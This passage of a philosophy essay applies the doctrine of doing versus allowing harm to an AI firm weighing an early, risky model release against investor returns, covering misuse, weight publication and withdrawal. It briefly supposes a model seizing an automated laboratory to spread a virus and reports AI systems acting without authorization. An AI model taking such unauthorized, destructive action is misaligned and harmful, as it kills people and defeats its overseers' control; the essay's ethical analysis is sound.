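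On Kamm's view, duties not to harm protect what people have independently of the person acting. If you hold my head under water, I lose a life I would have had without you, whereas if you let me drown, I lose only the life I would have had with your help. The two duties also differ in who would be imposed on first. A driver who swerves into a tree to avoid hitting a pedestrian keeps himself from imposing on the pedestrian. If he had to swerve into a tree to save a pedestrian from some other danger, the pedestrian's need would impose on him.

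What I have independently of you may still depend on somebody else. A stranger who switches off a patient's life support takes away something the patient had independently of the stranger, and Kamm counts this as killing. If the person providing the support stops, the patient loses only what that person was giving, so Kamm counts this as letting die, though it may still be wrong. She even thinks that killing someone who depends on you for life can be nearly equivalent to letting them die, if they lose only the life you were providing.

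The people the model might kill have their lives independently of the firm, while investors would get the extra $20 billion only through what the firm did. The firm depends on investors too, because their money paid for the model. That may well give them a claim on its profits, but not on the lives of people who owe them nothing.

Kamm also thinks that rights to aid are weaker than rights not to be killed, even when the aid is owed under a contract, as in her bodyguard example. She argues that refusing promised aid damages a person's links with others, while killing attacks their independence, and that we have to think of people as separate before we can think of them as linked. She makes a partial exception for promises that lead people into danger. If I jump into deep water because you promised to rescue me, your failure to do so comes closer to killing me. Investors who bought shares because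 a firm promised to put returns first could make a similar complaint, but they risked their savings rather than their lives.

### Scheffler on responsibility

Samuel Scheffler argues that we need something like the distinction between doing and allowing, however we define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides his argument into two main steps. The first is that anyone who accepts moral requirements must see themselves as having to regulate their own conduct. Regulating my conduct is something I do, not something I allow to happen, so by accepting moral requirements I already take special responsibility for what I do.

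The second step is that the requirements must reflect this special responsibility. If morality required only that people use every opportunity to produce the best outcome, we would be treating their agency, and our own, purely as a tool. But when we blame someone for failing to meet a requirement, we don't think their deserving it depends on how much good the blame would do. Scheffler concludes that a purely instrumental morality doesn't fit with holding one another responsible.

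If this is right, an AI firm's directors can't simply weigh what their firm does to people against other good and bad outcomes, at least if they regard themselves as answerable for it. But the argument doesn't show how much harder it is to justify doing harm than allowing it. It also doesn't distinguish between kinds of harm, so it applies to ruining someone financially as much as to killing them.

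### Bodies and money

Premise 1 doesn't distinguish physical harm from financial harm. If a critic showed that waiting harms investors, perhaps by destroying value their shares already have, the firm would be in the tram driver's position. The defender would then need a reason to protect people's bodies more firmly than their wealth.

Of these philosophers, only Woollard explicitly holds that protection against impositions on a person's body and mind is stricter, and harder to override, than protection of their other resources. The body belongs to a person in a more fundamental way, because they can't hand it over to anyone else and it remains theirs for as long as they live, whereas shares are made to be sold. Kamm offers some support for the same ranking when she says that rights against harm help to constitute the very idea of a separate person. A person who loses their savings is still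 a separate person, unlike someone who has been killed. But her principle about what people have independently of others also applies to property.

The remaining arguments help less. Quinn begins with the body, but his claims about ownership are general. Foot counts property among the things that others must leave alone, and Liu lists life, body and property together as things over which a person has authority. Libertarians, who often base all rights on self-ownership, have a similar difficulty. Leung, in *Priority of Individual Sovereignty*, considers it an unsolved problem for them that they don't give a person's body more moral weight than external things.

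One possible solution starts from *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, which observes that a person's claim to decide what happens to their body is "non-conventional", meaning that it doesn't depend on laws or customs. Shares, by contrast, exist only because of company law, which also determines what their owners may demand. A legislature could change shareholders' entitlements without wronging anyone, at least if it gave fair notice, but it could not make killing people for profit acceptable by changing the law.

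A defender who accepts this ranking could strengthen premise 1 to say that duties not to injure or kill people are harder to override than duties to help them or not to damage their wealth. The stronger premise would support waiting even if the delay harmed investors. It would not settle the matter for every sum of money and degree of danger, because Woollard's protections are not absolute. She allows, for instance, that people may speak without worrying about the tiny vibrations they cause in others' eardrums.

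## Objections that doing harm is no worse than allowing it

Critics of premise 1 think that duties not to harm only seem stronger than duties to help. They attribute this appearance to other things, such as the motives of typical killers or the way people think about losses.

### Rachels's bathtub cases

The American philosopher James Rachels made the best-known objection while writing about euthanasia. In 1973 the American Medical Association condemned mercy killing but said that dying patients and their families could choose to stop extraordinary treatment. Rachels (1975) argued in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* that this policy assumes killing is worse in itself than letting die. He tested that assumption with two cases that were as similar as he could make them.

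Smith will inherit a lot of money if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones will also inherit if his own young cousin dies, and he sneaks into the bathroom with the same plan. But as he comes in, the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the boy's head back under if necessary, but the boy drowns without Jones touching him.

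Rachels thought that Jones behaved no better than Smith. If letting die were less bad in itself, the fact that Jones only stood and watched would count somewhat in his favor, but it doesn't. Rachels concluded that the "bare difference" between killing and letting die has no moral importance. He suggested that people think otherwise because most killings they hear about are murders, while most cases of letting die they hear about involve doctors acting out of compassion. They therefore mistake a difference in motive for a moral difference between killing and letting die.

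One reply is that Rachels was testing a different claim. Liu points out that some philosophers, and Rachels seems to be one, take the doctrine to say that people who do harm are more reprehensible than people who allow it. Foot and Quinn both defended a claim about what it takes to justify doing harm, and Foot accepted that Jones might be just as evil as Smith. Neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, so the cases can't show whether Smith would have needed a better one. If each man could instead save five other children, Smith only by drowning his cousin and Jones only by leaving his cousin in the water while he ran to them, most people would excuse Jones but not Smith.

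*Killing, letting die and the bare difference argument* (1996) defends Rachels's reasoning that if the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in a properly matched pair of cases, it can't matter in itself. Shelly Kagan also rejects the doctrine, but he thinks this argument against it fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that the argument assumes each morally relevant factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount, when the factors might combine in some other way. If they multiplied, for example, doubling one of them would make no difference whenever another was zero.

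Kagan also observes that someone could describe another matched pair in which killing seems far worse. By Rachels's reasoning, that pair would prove that killing is worse in itself, so the same method could prove both conclusions. For the same reason, defenders of the doctrine can't establish it just by comparing the case where John shoves the parked car with the case where he leaves the rolling car alone.

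Kamm doubts that the bathtub cases are morally equal. If doctors could revive the child only by killing the man responsible, she thinks they could permissibly kill Smith but not Jones. *Frances Kamm and the Metaphysics of Morality* suggests that Kamm should worry when almost nobody, even among philosophers on her own side, shares the judgments her arguments depend on. Readers who think Jones is as bad as Smith may well not share this judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* mentions Richard Trammell's more modest objection that both men are so malicious that we might not notice any smaller moral difference between them.

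### Hill's third case

Scott Hill adds a case in which Jones finds his cousin already drowning and insists on killing him rather than letting him die. Hill thinks this is worse than what either man did in the original cases. Smith could not have got the inheritance by merely letting his cousin die, whereas the new Jones could have got it by doing nothing and killed the boy anyway. Hill explains the difference by holding that killing is worse than letting die.

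Zak Kopeikin replied with a case in which Smith finds his cousin unconscious in the water and tosses a coin to decide whether to hold him under or just watch him drown. It is hard to believe that Smith behaves worse if the toss leads him to hold his cousin under than if it leads him to watch. Hill, in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, answers that people stop seeing moral differences when a story draws attention to luck. He compares two drunk drivers who both drive onto the curb, one of whom happens to kill a family. That driver seems to have done something worse, until someone points out that only luck separates the two.

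Kopeikin also worried that Hill's third case seems worse only because it is more violent, so Hill offers a version with a gentle but deadly gas. Jones is about to release the gas when he notices that an accidental leak will kill his cousin anyway. He repairs the leak so that he can kill the boy himself.

A critic could say that Jones just has a nastier preference in this case. Hill responds that a preference for killing would be worse than a preference for letting die only if killing were worse. Hill compares this to a murderer's insistence on wearing a green shirt, which makes the murder no worse. But a preference can be nasty even when its object is not especially bad. Someone might insist on breaking bad news himself because he enjoys watching people's faces fall, though the news is no worse for coming from him. So Hill's third case may only show that Jones is crueler than he first seemed.

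Hill's last pair of cases avoids this problem because neither case involves malice. In the first, you spend $3,400 over four years on video games, fancy beer, dental work, internet service and books for your children, when the money could have saved a child's life. In the second, you receive the same things in exchange for pressing buttons that cause a child to die. Hill thinks only the first is permissible.

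This pair is also much closer to the release case than the bathtub cases are, because it involves getting ordinary benefits while a stranger dies. A consequentialist could insist that spending the money on yourself is wrong too. But Rachels argues that we think killing is worse because murderers have worse motives than doctors, and that explanation doesn't work here, because in both cases you just want the beer and the books.

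### Can any account make the difference matter?

Bennett and Kagan made a more general objection. An account of the difference between doing and allowing harm should both agree with our judgments about particular cases and pick out something that matters morally. They argued that no account does both.

Bennett distinguished doing harm from allowing it by how many of a person's possible movements would have led to the harm. He argued that this distinction has no moral importance in itself, and most people see none in the number of movements, although Woollard has argued that the distinction does matter. Bennett thought that people who see a moral difference are noticing how easy the harm was to avoid. If few of the things you could do would cause a death, the death is usually easy to avoid, while if almost all of them would, it may be quite hard to prevent. Bennett thought it worse to be involved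 in a harm that you could easily have avoided. But when a killing and a letting die are equally hard to avoid, and nothing else separates them, he saw no moral difference. On this view, if a firm had to give up $20 billion to avoid killing ten people, it would also have to give up the same amount to save ten strangers from a disease, other things being equal.

Bennett also criticized the idea that people aren't responsible for a harm that would have happened without them. If someone drowns while you are asleep, we can't conclude anything from the death about how you behaved. But if you are awake and could throw a rope but don't, the death results from your choice, even though it would also have happened if you had been asleep. Bennett thought only a muddle could lead anyone to treat these situations as similar.

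Bennett's argument against the doctrine is convincing only if his account captures the distinction that people care about. Frances Howard-Snyder's example of an assassin called Sassan suggests that it doesn't. Sassan shoots Victor dead while a second assassin, Baxter, watches from across the street, ready to shoot Victor himself if Sassan hesitates. Almost anything Sassan could have done would have ended with Victor dead, so Bennett's account groups Sassan with people who let others die. But Sassan clearly kills Victor. Bennett replied that Victor would at least have died later if Sassan hadn't fired. Howard-Snyder then changed the example so that Baxter's bullet would have killed Victor at exactly the same moment.

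According to Liu, the demand for an account that fits our judgments is the less serious part of the challenge. Philosophers have no satisfactory definition of knowledge either, but that doesn't show that nobody knows anything. The doctrine would fail, though, if nobody could explain why the difference between doing and allowing harm matters. Defenders could explain this for typical cases and admit that they have no definition that covers the rest.

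Woollard comes closest to meeting both demands, because she uses her account of doing and allowing to explain why people need protection from harm. If her argument about what belongs to people succeeds, Bennett and Kagan were wrong to think the difference could not matter. But Blair's example of the oxygen-burning bomb shows that her account gives the wrong answer in some cases.

### The disease experiment

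Other critics argue that our judgments about doing and allowing come from a known psychological effect. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between two programs for fighting it. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose A.

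The researchers offered a second group the same programs in different words. Under program C, 400 people would die. Under program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. C is equivalent to A, and D to B, but 22 percent of this group chose C and 78 percent chose D.

Kahneman and Tversky attributed the reversal to the different baselines that the two wordings suggest. If people start by thinking of all 600 as dead, those who survive are a gain. Saving 600 people doesn't feel three times as good as saving 200, so saving 200 for certain seems better than a one-third chance of saving 600. If people start by thinking of all 600 as alive, the deaths are losses. Since 600 deaths don't feel one and a half times as bad as 400, a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths seems better than 400 deaths for certain.

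Researchers have found that people care more about losing something than about failing to gain it. *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses* (Colombo 2018) describes a survey in which people wanted more money to give up a healthy knee than to forgo getting a lost one back.

Tamara Horowitz used this second finding in *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory* (1998) to challenge Quinn's use of Foot's rescue cases. When rescuers leave a man behind to save five others, we may think of him as already lost, so his death is only a failure to gain. When they have to drive over him to save the five, we start by thinking of him as alive, so his death is a loss. Horowitz argued that this would explain why driving over him seems worse, without any moral principle about doing and allowing.

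Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues more broadly that if changing the wording of a case can change our moral judgments about it, those judgments are unreliable, and we need an independent reason to trust them. If he is right, this is a serious problem for the defenses of premise 1, which depend heavily on such judgments.

Kamm replied that the difference between doing and allowing harm remains even when everyone involved stands to lose something. Suppose that a plague of poisonous snakes will reach a town in a few hours and kill everyone who has not had anti-venom. You are driving five people to hospital to get it, but you can arrive in time only by driving over someone who is blocking the road. All six are alive and well, so any death would be a loss. Yet it still seems wrong to kill one person to save five.

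Kamm also denied that rewording the disease case changes what the programs do. The disease kills people under every program, so whoever chooses a program allows those deaths rather than causing them. She therefore thought careful reflection would correct the mistake. *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory* (1999) makes the related criticism that Horowitz misunderstands how people use reflection to assess their first moral reactions.

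Colombo doubts that the second part of Kamm's reply works, because it relies on Kamm's own definition of doing harm. If our judgments about cases support the definition, we can't use the definition to decide which judgments to keep. But Colombo also suggests that we could explain the experiment differently. The words "400 people will die" may make choosing that program feel like killing 400 people, while "200 people will be saved" makes the other deaths seem like a side effect of doing good. If so, people chose differently because they cared about the distinction between doing and allowing harm, and the experiment doesn't explain that distinction away.

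On Colombo's explanation, wording can still influence whether people classify something as doing or allowing harm. Colombo thinks this happens mainly in unclear cases, and the disease case is one of them, since neither program is obviously right. It seems much harder to reword the snake case so that driving over the person would be acceptable. The experiment is a good reason to distrust judgments that change with the description, but not much reason to distrust the rest.

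### Parfit and the bystander's tram

Derek Parfit used Thomson's bystander case against the doctrine. If the bystander may switch the tram, as most people think, he may kill one person rather than let five die. Parfit concluded that a threat's heading toward one group of people and not another is no reason against redirecting it.

Kamm's version of the case, with five people on each track, counts against this conclusion, because the bystander must not switch the tram. Kamm infers that the bystander may switch it when doing so saves five people and kills one because the extra lives saved justify the killing, not because killing and letting die are morally the same. The tram's original direction may not matter in itself, but it may accompany something that does.

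Thomson changed her mind in 2008 and decided that the bystander may not switch the tram. She imagined that he could also send it onto a third track, where it would kill only him. Few people would do that, and she thought that someone who wouldn't give up his own life to save the others has no right to take a stranger's, just as he has no right to steal someone's wallet to give the money to charity.

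William Fitzpatrick replied that the comparison with theft is misleading. Theft is wrong except in exceptional cases, he argued, and the thief's wish to keep his own money doesn't make a case exceptional. In his view, the tram case is exceptional, and morality can't demand that people sacrifice their own lives, but there is still a strong reason to reduce the number of deaths. Parfit can't use the case against the doctrine if Thomson is right, and even if Fitzpatrick is right, Parfit still has to explain why the bystander may not switch the tram when there are five people on each track.

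### The release case without premise 1

If the critics are right that premise 1 is false, our other moral views have to change a good deal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there should then be no objection to bombing innocent civilians when it would minimize total deaths in war, but there should be an outcry about our failure to save millions of children from malnutrition and disease. Woollard, quoted by Colombo, says morality would have to be either far more permissive or far more demanding than we think. Either we could kill people to protect our own projects, or we would constantly have to make sacrifices to save others.

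Rachels's discussion of the bathtub cases fits the more demanding option, since he condemned Jones as strongly as Smith. A critic of premise 1 can therefore still think that killing people for money is terrible. For such a critic, however, whether an AI firm should put safety ahead of its investors' returns depends on what each would achieve. Caviola and Greene's *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* describes utilitarianism, the most familiar consequentialist theory, as the view that we should improve the lives of humans and other sentient beings as much as possible.

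A utilitarian could well tell the firm to wait. Death takes away everything a person would have enjoyed, whereas extra money usually does little for people who are already rich. If most of the $20 billion went to wealthy investors, ten expected deaths might be worse than losing the money. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000, the expected deaths would rise to a thousand and the case for waiting would be much stronger.

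But on the original figures, investors give up $2 billion for each expected death that the delay avoids, and money can save lives too. At the $3,400 per child in Hill's example, saving ten lives would cost $34,000, which is less than two dollars out of every million that investors would gain from an early release. If they gave away just that much, and would not have given it otherwise, the donations would be expected to save as many lives as the early release took. Giving away the whole $20 billion would save almost six million lives at that price, although the price would surely rise long before all the money was spent. So a utilitarian who expected investors to be generous should favor an early release.

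The ranking could also reverse if the model itself saved lives. Suppose that releasing it six months early would save 11 people through better medical diagnoses but expose others to a risk that amounts to ten expected deaths. A consequentialist who cared only about the expected number of deaths would say that the firm must release it, because waiting would lead to one more expected death. Someone who accepted premise 1 and applied it to risks would say that saving 11 people is not nearly enough to justify imposing that risk.

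Consequentialists have a reason to want firms to put safety first as a general policy. A firm that stands to gain $20 billion may underestimate the danger. If it thinks the chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000 when it is really 1 in 100, the expected number of deaths is 10,000, not ten. Following a strict rule could therefore be safer than having firms weigh the risks and benefits of each release themselves. But consequentialists would support the rule only as long as it produced better results than the alternatives.

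Consequentialists can still accept premise 1. Liu defends the asymmetry within a consequentialist framework by counting unjust interference with a person as a bad outcome in addition to the person's death. The size of the asymmetry depends on how bad the interference is. If it made each death a tenth worse, the firm would need to save 12 people rather than 11 to justify ten expected deaths. Liu leaves open whether killing one person is harder to justify than letting five die, so this version of the doctrine may give safety little extra protection.

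Without premise 1, we can still say that a firm should not release a model when the expected harm clearly outweighs the good the release would do. We can also say that strangers' lives count as much as investors' lives, and that it is wrong to kill people for a trivial gain. But we need premise 1, or something like it, to say that a firm must give up much more to avoid killing people than to save the same number from some other danger. We also need it to say that the firm should wait even when an early release would do somewhat more good overall.

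## Whether building and releasing a dangerous AI system counts as doing harm

Premise 2 is that releasing a dangerous system without adequate safeguards is doing harm if people die as a result. The release case doesn't specify how they would die, and the premise is easier to defend for some kinds of disaster than for others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, from misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm, and adds that many real risks involve both. A firm might also publish a model in a form it can never take back, or leave a system in use after learning that it is dangerous.

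### A system that acts harmfully by itself

Suppose the model in the release case takes control of an automated laboratory without being asked and spreads a virus that kills a million people. No real system has done anything so destructive, but AI systems at several firms have acted without authorization, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

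All six accounts of doing harm seem to imply that the firm does harm here. The virus would not have spread if the firm had never existed, or if its managers had been asleep on the day of the release. The firm starts the fatal sequence of events, its most direct contribution is an action, and few of the other things it could have done would have led to the deaths. An unbroken chain of positive facts connects the release to the deaths.

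The firm could object that the model did the killing. Whether this helps depends on whether the model is an agent that makes its own choices. If it is, the firm might say that it only failed to restrain somebody else. If the model is a mere object, releasing it is like pushing a boulder down a slope, and the model can't be blamed any more than the boulder can. Philosophers disagree about whether even driverless cars are agents. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves think that such machines are closer to natural disasters than to people, because they lack consciousness and so can't act for reasons. Christian List thinks that they have beliefs and desires and could one day be morally responsible, much as a company can.

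Woollard argues in *The New Trolley Problem* that our present concepts may not settle who does harm when a machine does. She begins with an ordinary car that skids toward a pedestrian while its driver sits frozen with fear. The driver does harm without moving or wanting the car to continue, because we treat the car as an extension of the driver's body. But someone who watches a log roll toward an enemy when they could easily stop it only allows the harm, even if they are delighted by it. Quinn was right that people can do harm through objects while doing nothing, but Woollard thinks he was wrong to explain this by their control over the object and their intentions.

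People have developed a shared sense of who counts as doing what an ordinary car does. They have not done so for driverless cars, and nobody has the same relationship to a driverless car as a driver has to an ordinary one. Woollard thinks we may need new conventions to decide when a designer, manufacturer or owner counts as doing what the driverless car does. We could even decide to treat the car itself as an agent.

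Woollard does not think every convention would be acceptable. Suppose a driverless car is rushing a dying passenger to hospital and a pedestrian is trapped in the road ahead. The car must stop, even though the passenger will then die. The simplest explanation is that driving on would be a kind of doing harm. Some constraint must therefore apply to machines, though *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* calls its precise form "as-yet-unsettled".

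This helps an AI firm less than it may seem to. Woollard leaves open which people do harm when a machine does, and the laboratory's owners might share responsibility if they carelessly gave the model access. But a convention under which nobody did harm would leave the victims as unprotected as the pedestrian would be if the car could drive on. In *Autonomised harming*, Eggert (2023) points out that we judge whether harming is permissible by considering rights and duties, and that artificial agents have neither. If the model has no duty not to kill people, the people who build and use it are the obvious candidates to have that duty.

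### A release that someone else misuses

Now suppose that the model does only what its users ask, and a terrorist follows its instructions to make the virus. The deaths would not have happened if the firm had never existed, and the firm's most direct contribution to them is still an action. So the existence test, which Kagan discusses but rejects, and the accounts of Donagan, Quinn and Bennett again suggest that the firm does harm.

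However, tests like these can count too many acts as doing harm. In *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, Hosein imagines that I accidentally trip a traveler at an airport. The traveler misses her flight, and a stranger murders her while she waits for the next one. She would have lived if I hadn't tripped her, but I didn't kill her. Hosein explains this partly by the murderer's free choice, which came between my act and the traveler's death. Woollard's test has the same problem if we can trace a chain of positive facts from my foot to the murder. Woollard's account would then need a further rule about other people's choices.

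Someone can still be responsible for harm that results from another person's choice. Hosein thinks people share responsibility for a crime if they encourage it or deliberately supply the means, as the Sudanese government did when it armed the Janjaweed militia for raids in Darfur. An AI firm is somewhere between that government and the person at the airport. Unlike the government, it doesn't pick out a terrorist and offer help, but it may know that its model can guide an amateur through making a virus and that someone is likely to try. The more it knows, the less it resembles someone who trips a stranger by accident.

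On Foot's account, which Samuel Rickless defends on this point, the firm could claim that it removed an obstacle to the attack, the terrorist's ignorance, and so only enabled the attack, which is a way of allowing it. But Jonathan Schaffer points out that in many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet by removing a barrier, and shooting someone is plainly doing harm. Rickless also makes an exception for opening the trapdoor beneath a man with a noose around his neck, because nothing was threatening the man until then. If the terrorist formed his plan only after seeing what the model could do, no threat was under way before the release either. A defender of Foot could still reply that the terrorist, not the firm, started the fatal sequence.

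According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeff McMahan thinks that removing a barrier to harm is sometimes doing harm and sometimes allowing it. In one of his cases, your accountant is about to give a tenth of your income to save people in a poor village, and you phone to stop him. McMahan thinks you only allow the villagers to die. But he thinks an enemy who pulls away the net that a firefighter has placed beneath a falling person kills that person. In his view, removing a barrier is allowing harm only if you provided the barrier yourself and it either depends on your continued effort or isn't yet working.

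The terrorist's ignorance had protected the public, and the firm didn't provide that protection, so McMahan's rule suggests that the firm does harm by removing it. But suppose the firm built a filter to block dangerous requests and later switched it off to save money. The filter belonged to the firm and needed upkeep, so the rule seems to imply that the firm only allowed the attack. That is hard to believe, because the filter protected people from the firm's own product. The rule works better for rescuers, who did not create the danger.

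Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland distinguish enabling harm from both doing and allowing it. They think that people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it. If they are right, premise 2 is false for many cases of misuse. A weaker version of the argument would still hold, since the firm would have to sacrifice more to avoid enabling an attack than to protect strangers from a danger it had nothing to do with.

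### Publishing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set by its developer through training, that determine how it responds. A firm that keeps them private can run the model on its own computers, refuse certain requests and cut off users who misuse it. If the firm publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and the firm can't get the copies back. Anyone with a copy can run the model privately and retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse.

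A firm can do harm through a published model even though it no longer controls the model, just as someone who pushes a boulder down a hill does harm even though they can't control it afterward. We have to judge the decision to publish, which the firm did control. As before, the firm does harm on every account if a copy of the model spreads the virus by itself, but the accounts differ if a terrorist uses a copy.

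Although publishing a model makes an attack harder to stop, it may also weaken the firm's connection to that attack, which can make it harder to say that the firm did the harm. Hosein thinks that people are less responsible for an effect of their conduct when several other events come between the two. For example, one person might retrain a published model and pass it to another, who uses it in an attack years later.

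Another objection to publishing a model's weights doesn't depend on whether the firm does harm or enables it. In *Letting Climate Change*, Unruh imagines an agent who can press a button that will stop her from reversing a decision later. Unruh observes that if we ought to reverse wrong decisions when we can, it seems equally plausible that we ought not to deprive ourselves of the chance. She doesn't think the doctrine of doing and allowing settles such cases. But her point gives firms reason to be surer that a model is safe before publishing its weights than before offering it through a service they can shut down.

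### Leaving a dangerous system in use

Sometimes a firm releases a model in good faith, discovers the danger later, and leaves the model in use. If the firm sells access through the internet, its computers answer every request. On Foot's account it is then doing harm, because it is sustaining the harmful sequence, even though it may seem to be only allowing harm, like John when he doesn't move the rock into the path of the rolling car. Quinn would probably agree that the firm is doing harm, because it lets the model run for the sake of revenue, much as his train passenger lets the train run in order to reach his destination.

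The firm's conduct is harder to classify if the model is already on customers' machines and the firm merely fails to send a warning or a repair. Philosophers have studied a similar problem in a case called Poisoner. In the morning, a woman puts poison in a teapot from which a man drinks every afternoon. She can still warn him. If she doesn't, he will die and she will have killed him, but her silence in the afternoon isn't itself a killing. Jason Hanna describes her silence as failing to prevent her earlier behavior from constituting killing.

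Hanna argues that failing to stop harm one has already set in motion is harder to justify than merely allowing harm, but easier to justify than doing it. Suppose a woman has poisoned a man's tea and can either warn him or save five strangers from drowning. She should warn him, even though people who merely have to choose whom to rescue should normally save the larger number. Now suppose that five people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them in time only by driving over and killing an unconscious person on a mountain road. She must not do this, although it would be right if letting her poison kill the five were as bad as killing them now.

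Ingmar Persson thinks defenders of the doctrine can't explain both judgments. To explain why the woman should warn her victim, they must say that she has a special concern with her own killings, but Persson finds something repulsively self-indulgent in caring more about one's own violations of rights than about everyone else's. To explain why she may not drive over the person on the road, they must say that what she does now matters more than what she did this morning, which he finds mysterious.

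Unruh replies that the poisoner's silence is an unusual case of allowing harm, and that it is harder to justify than ordinary cases because the poisoner has special obligations to people she has wronged by putting them at risk. These obligations don't allow her to kill someone else, which explains the case on the mountain road. Hanna considered a similar explanation and rejected it.

Unruh's explanation is weaker when applied to a firm that released its model in good faith. She thinks the poisoner should warn the man regardless of whether the poisoner meant to kill him, was careless, or was hiding the poison from someone worse. But if a firm took every reasonable precaution, it isn't obvious that releasing the model wronged anyone. Unruh could say that creating the risk is enough to give the firm a special obligation. The law sometimes takes a similar view of people whose earlier conduct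 endangered others.

If the poisoner must warn one man instead of saving five strangers, a lower share price can hardly excuse a firm from warning its customers. Withdrawing a model could also hurt people, for instance if hospitals had come to depend on it. On Kamm's view, the firm would be letting patients die, not killing them, because it would be ending help it was providing. Their lives would still count, and protecting them might be a good reason to withdraw the model gradually.

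### Whether an organization can do harm

These examples treat a firm like a person, but a firm's managers change, and perhaps no single employee made the fatal decision. Unruh thinks that companies and governments can still let themselves do harm over time. In her example, a city council bought cheap, faulty switches for its railway years ago and now refuses to replace them. The council lets itself do harm, whereas a campaign group that could have pressed for new switches only allows the harm.

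The legal scholars Stephen Holmes, Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argue that the difference between doing and allowing harm has no moral importance for states. One of their arguments is that a state has to do a great deal to avoid harming people. To avoid imprisoning the innocent, it must pay for courts, inspectors and ways of enforcing their decisions, just as it must pay for police to protect people from crime. Hosein answers that this confuses doing harm with acting. A driver who has swerved onto the sidewalk must turn the wheel to avoid hitting a pedestrian, but if he fails to turn it and the pedestrian dies, he has still killed him. Similarly, six months of safety work would take money and effort, but it isn't charity if an AI firm needs it to avoid killing people.

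Sunstein and Vermeule also ask us to suppose that every execution would deter 18 murders. They argue that if a state knew this and executed nobody, it would be as involved in the extra murders as it would be in an execution. Hosein objects that by similar reasoning we could hold churches, banks and sports clubs responsible for murders, because their decisions affect where people live and whom they meet.

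Their remaining argument is that the state has a special responsibility to protect its citizens. Hosein replies that this responsibility also gives the state an extra reason not to harm them, so it doesn't change the balance between protecting citizens and not harming them. In any case, the argument is weaker for AI firms, which have no such general responsibility to the public.

Whether the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to organizations depends partly on why it matters. Woollard notes that Foot and Quinn defend it by appealing to the victim's rights. That defense extends to companies, since someone killed by a company had the same rights as someone killed by a neighbor. Scheffler's argument is harder to extend because it starts from how people see their own agency. Woollard's own defense is partly that people need protection from harm, which carries over easily because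 they need it whoever threatens them. She also argues that people need permission to allow harm, but a company has no body, and people need this permission mainly so that others can't commandeer their bodies.

Woollard makes this point about a driverless car with no passengers. Requiring the car to get in the way of a crash would not require anyone to use their own body to help others, and she thinks the permission to withhold resources other than one's body is much weaker. She suggests that society could require such cars to minimize deaths as a condition of being on the road. If the same is true of AI firms, allowing harm may be harder to justify for a firm than for an individual. The difference between doing and allowing harm would then matter less for firms, but releasing a dangerous model would be no easier to justify.

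### The plea that a rival would build it anyway

Frances Howard-Snyder's example of a torturer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that a firm can't excuse releasing a harmful model by saying that a rival is about to release one just as dangerous. Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. If he had stayed home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. If the only test were whether the victim would have died without Franz, then Franz merely allowed the death. But Franz obviously killed the victim, and Howard-Snyder thinks that what Franz did is no less wrong because Hans would have done it otherwise. The same is true of the assassin Sassan, who also had a backup waiting.

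If Franz could excuse himself by saying that Hans would have killed the victim anyway, Hans could have used the same excuse had he been the killer. Two firms racing to release dangerous models could likewise each point to the other, and neither would have done harm, whichever model killed people. The excuse is also weaker for a firm than for Franz, because Hans would certainly have killed the same person at the same moment, whereas a rival's model might come out a year later, have different faults or never appear.

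A consequentialist would take the plea more seriously, because waiting saves nobody if the rival is sure to cause the same disaster. But someone who accepts premise 1 can say that the victims have a claim against whoever kills them, even if somebody else was willing to kill them.

### The plea that building first reduces the danger

A firm might instead argue that it makes the world safer by building powerful AI before careless firms do. This is a stronger claim than the plea about rivals, which is only that the firm makes things no worse. People who believe in constraints on doing harm would normally reject this justification, even if the firm had helped create the danger it now wants to reduce. In Hosein's example, I give a villain a harpoon, which he uses to puncture a raft carrying five people. I then have an especially strong duty to save the five, but I still may not run someone over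 to reach them.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) offers a more careful version of the firms' case. Amodei argues that because many organizations can build powerful AI, the danger depends on how well they train, test and safeguard their models and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks Anthropic can make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist, by publishing safety methods and giving its rivals commercial reasons to copy its practices. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them.

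Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also disclosed a training delay.

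If Anthropic can build AI without endangering anyone, it doesn't need to justify doing harm. If it can't, its justification depends largely on who bears the risk. A doctor may give an unconscious patient a dangerous drug that improves that patient's own chance of survival, but may not give it to one patient for the sake of others. Likewise, AI firms have a much stronger case if their work makes each person safer than if it makes some people safer by putting others in danger.

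Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the strategy is beneficial even on balance. He argues that by racing to build more powerful AI while setting an example on safety, Anthropic encourages other firms to compete on both, and he considers its safety standards badly inadequate. He also points out that a firm can set an example from second place. Amodei accepts this but thinks the leading firm has more influence.

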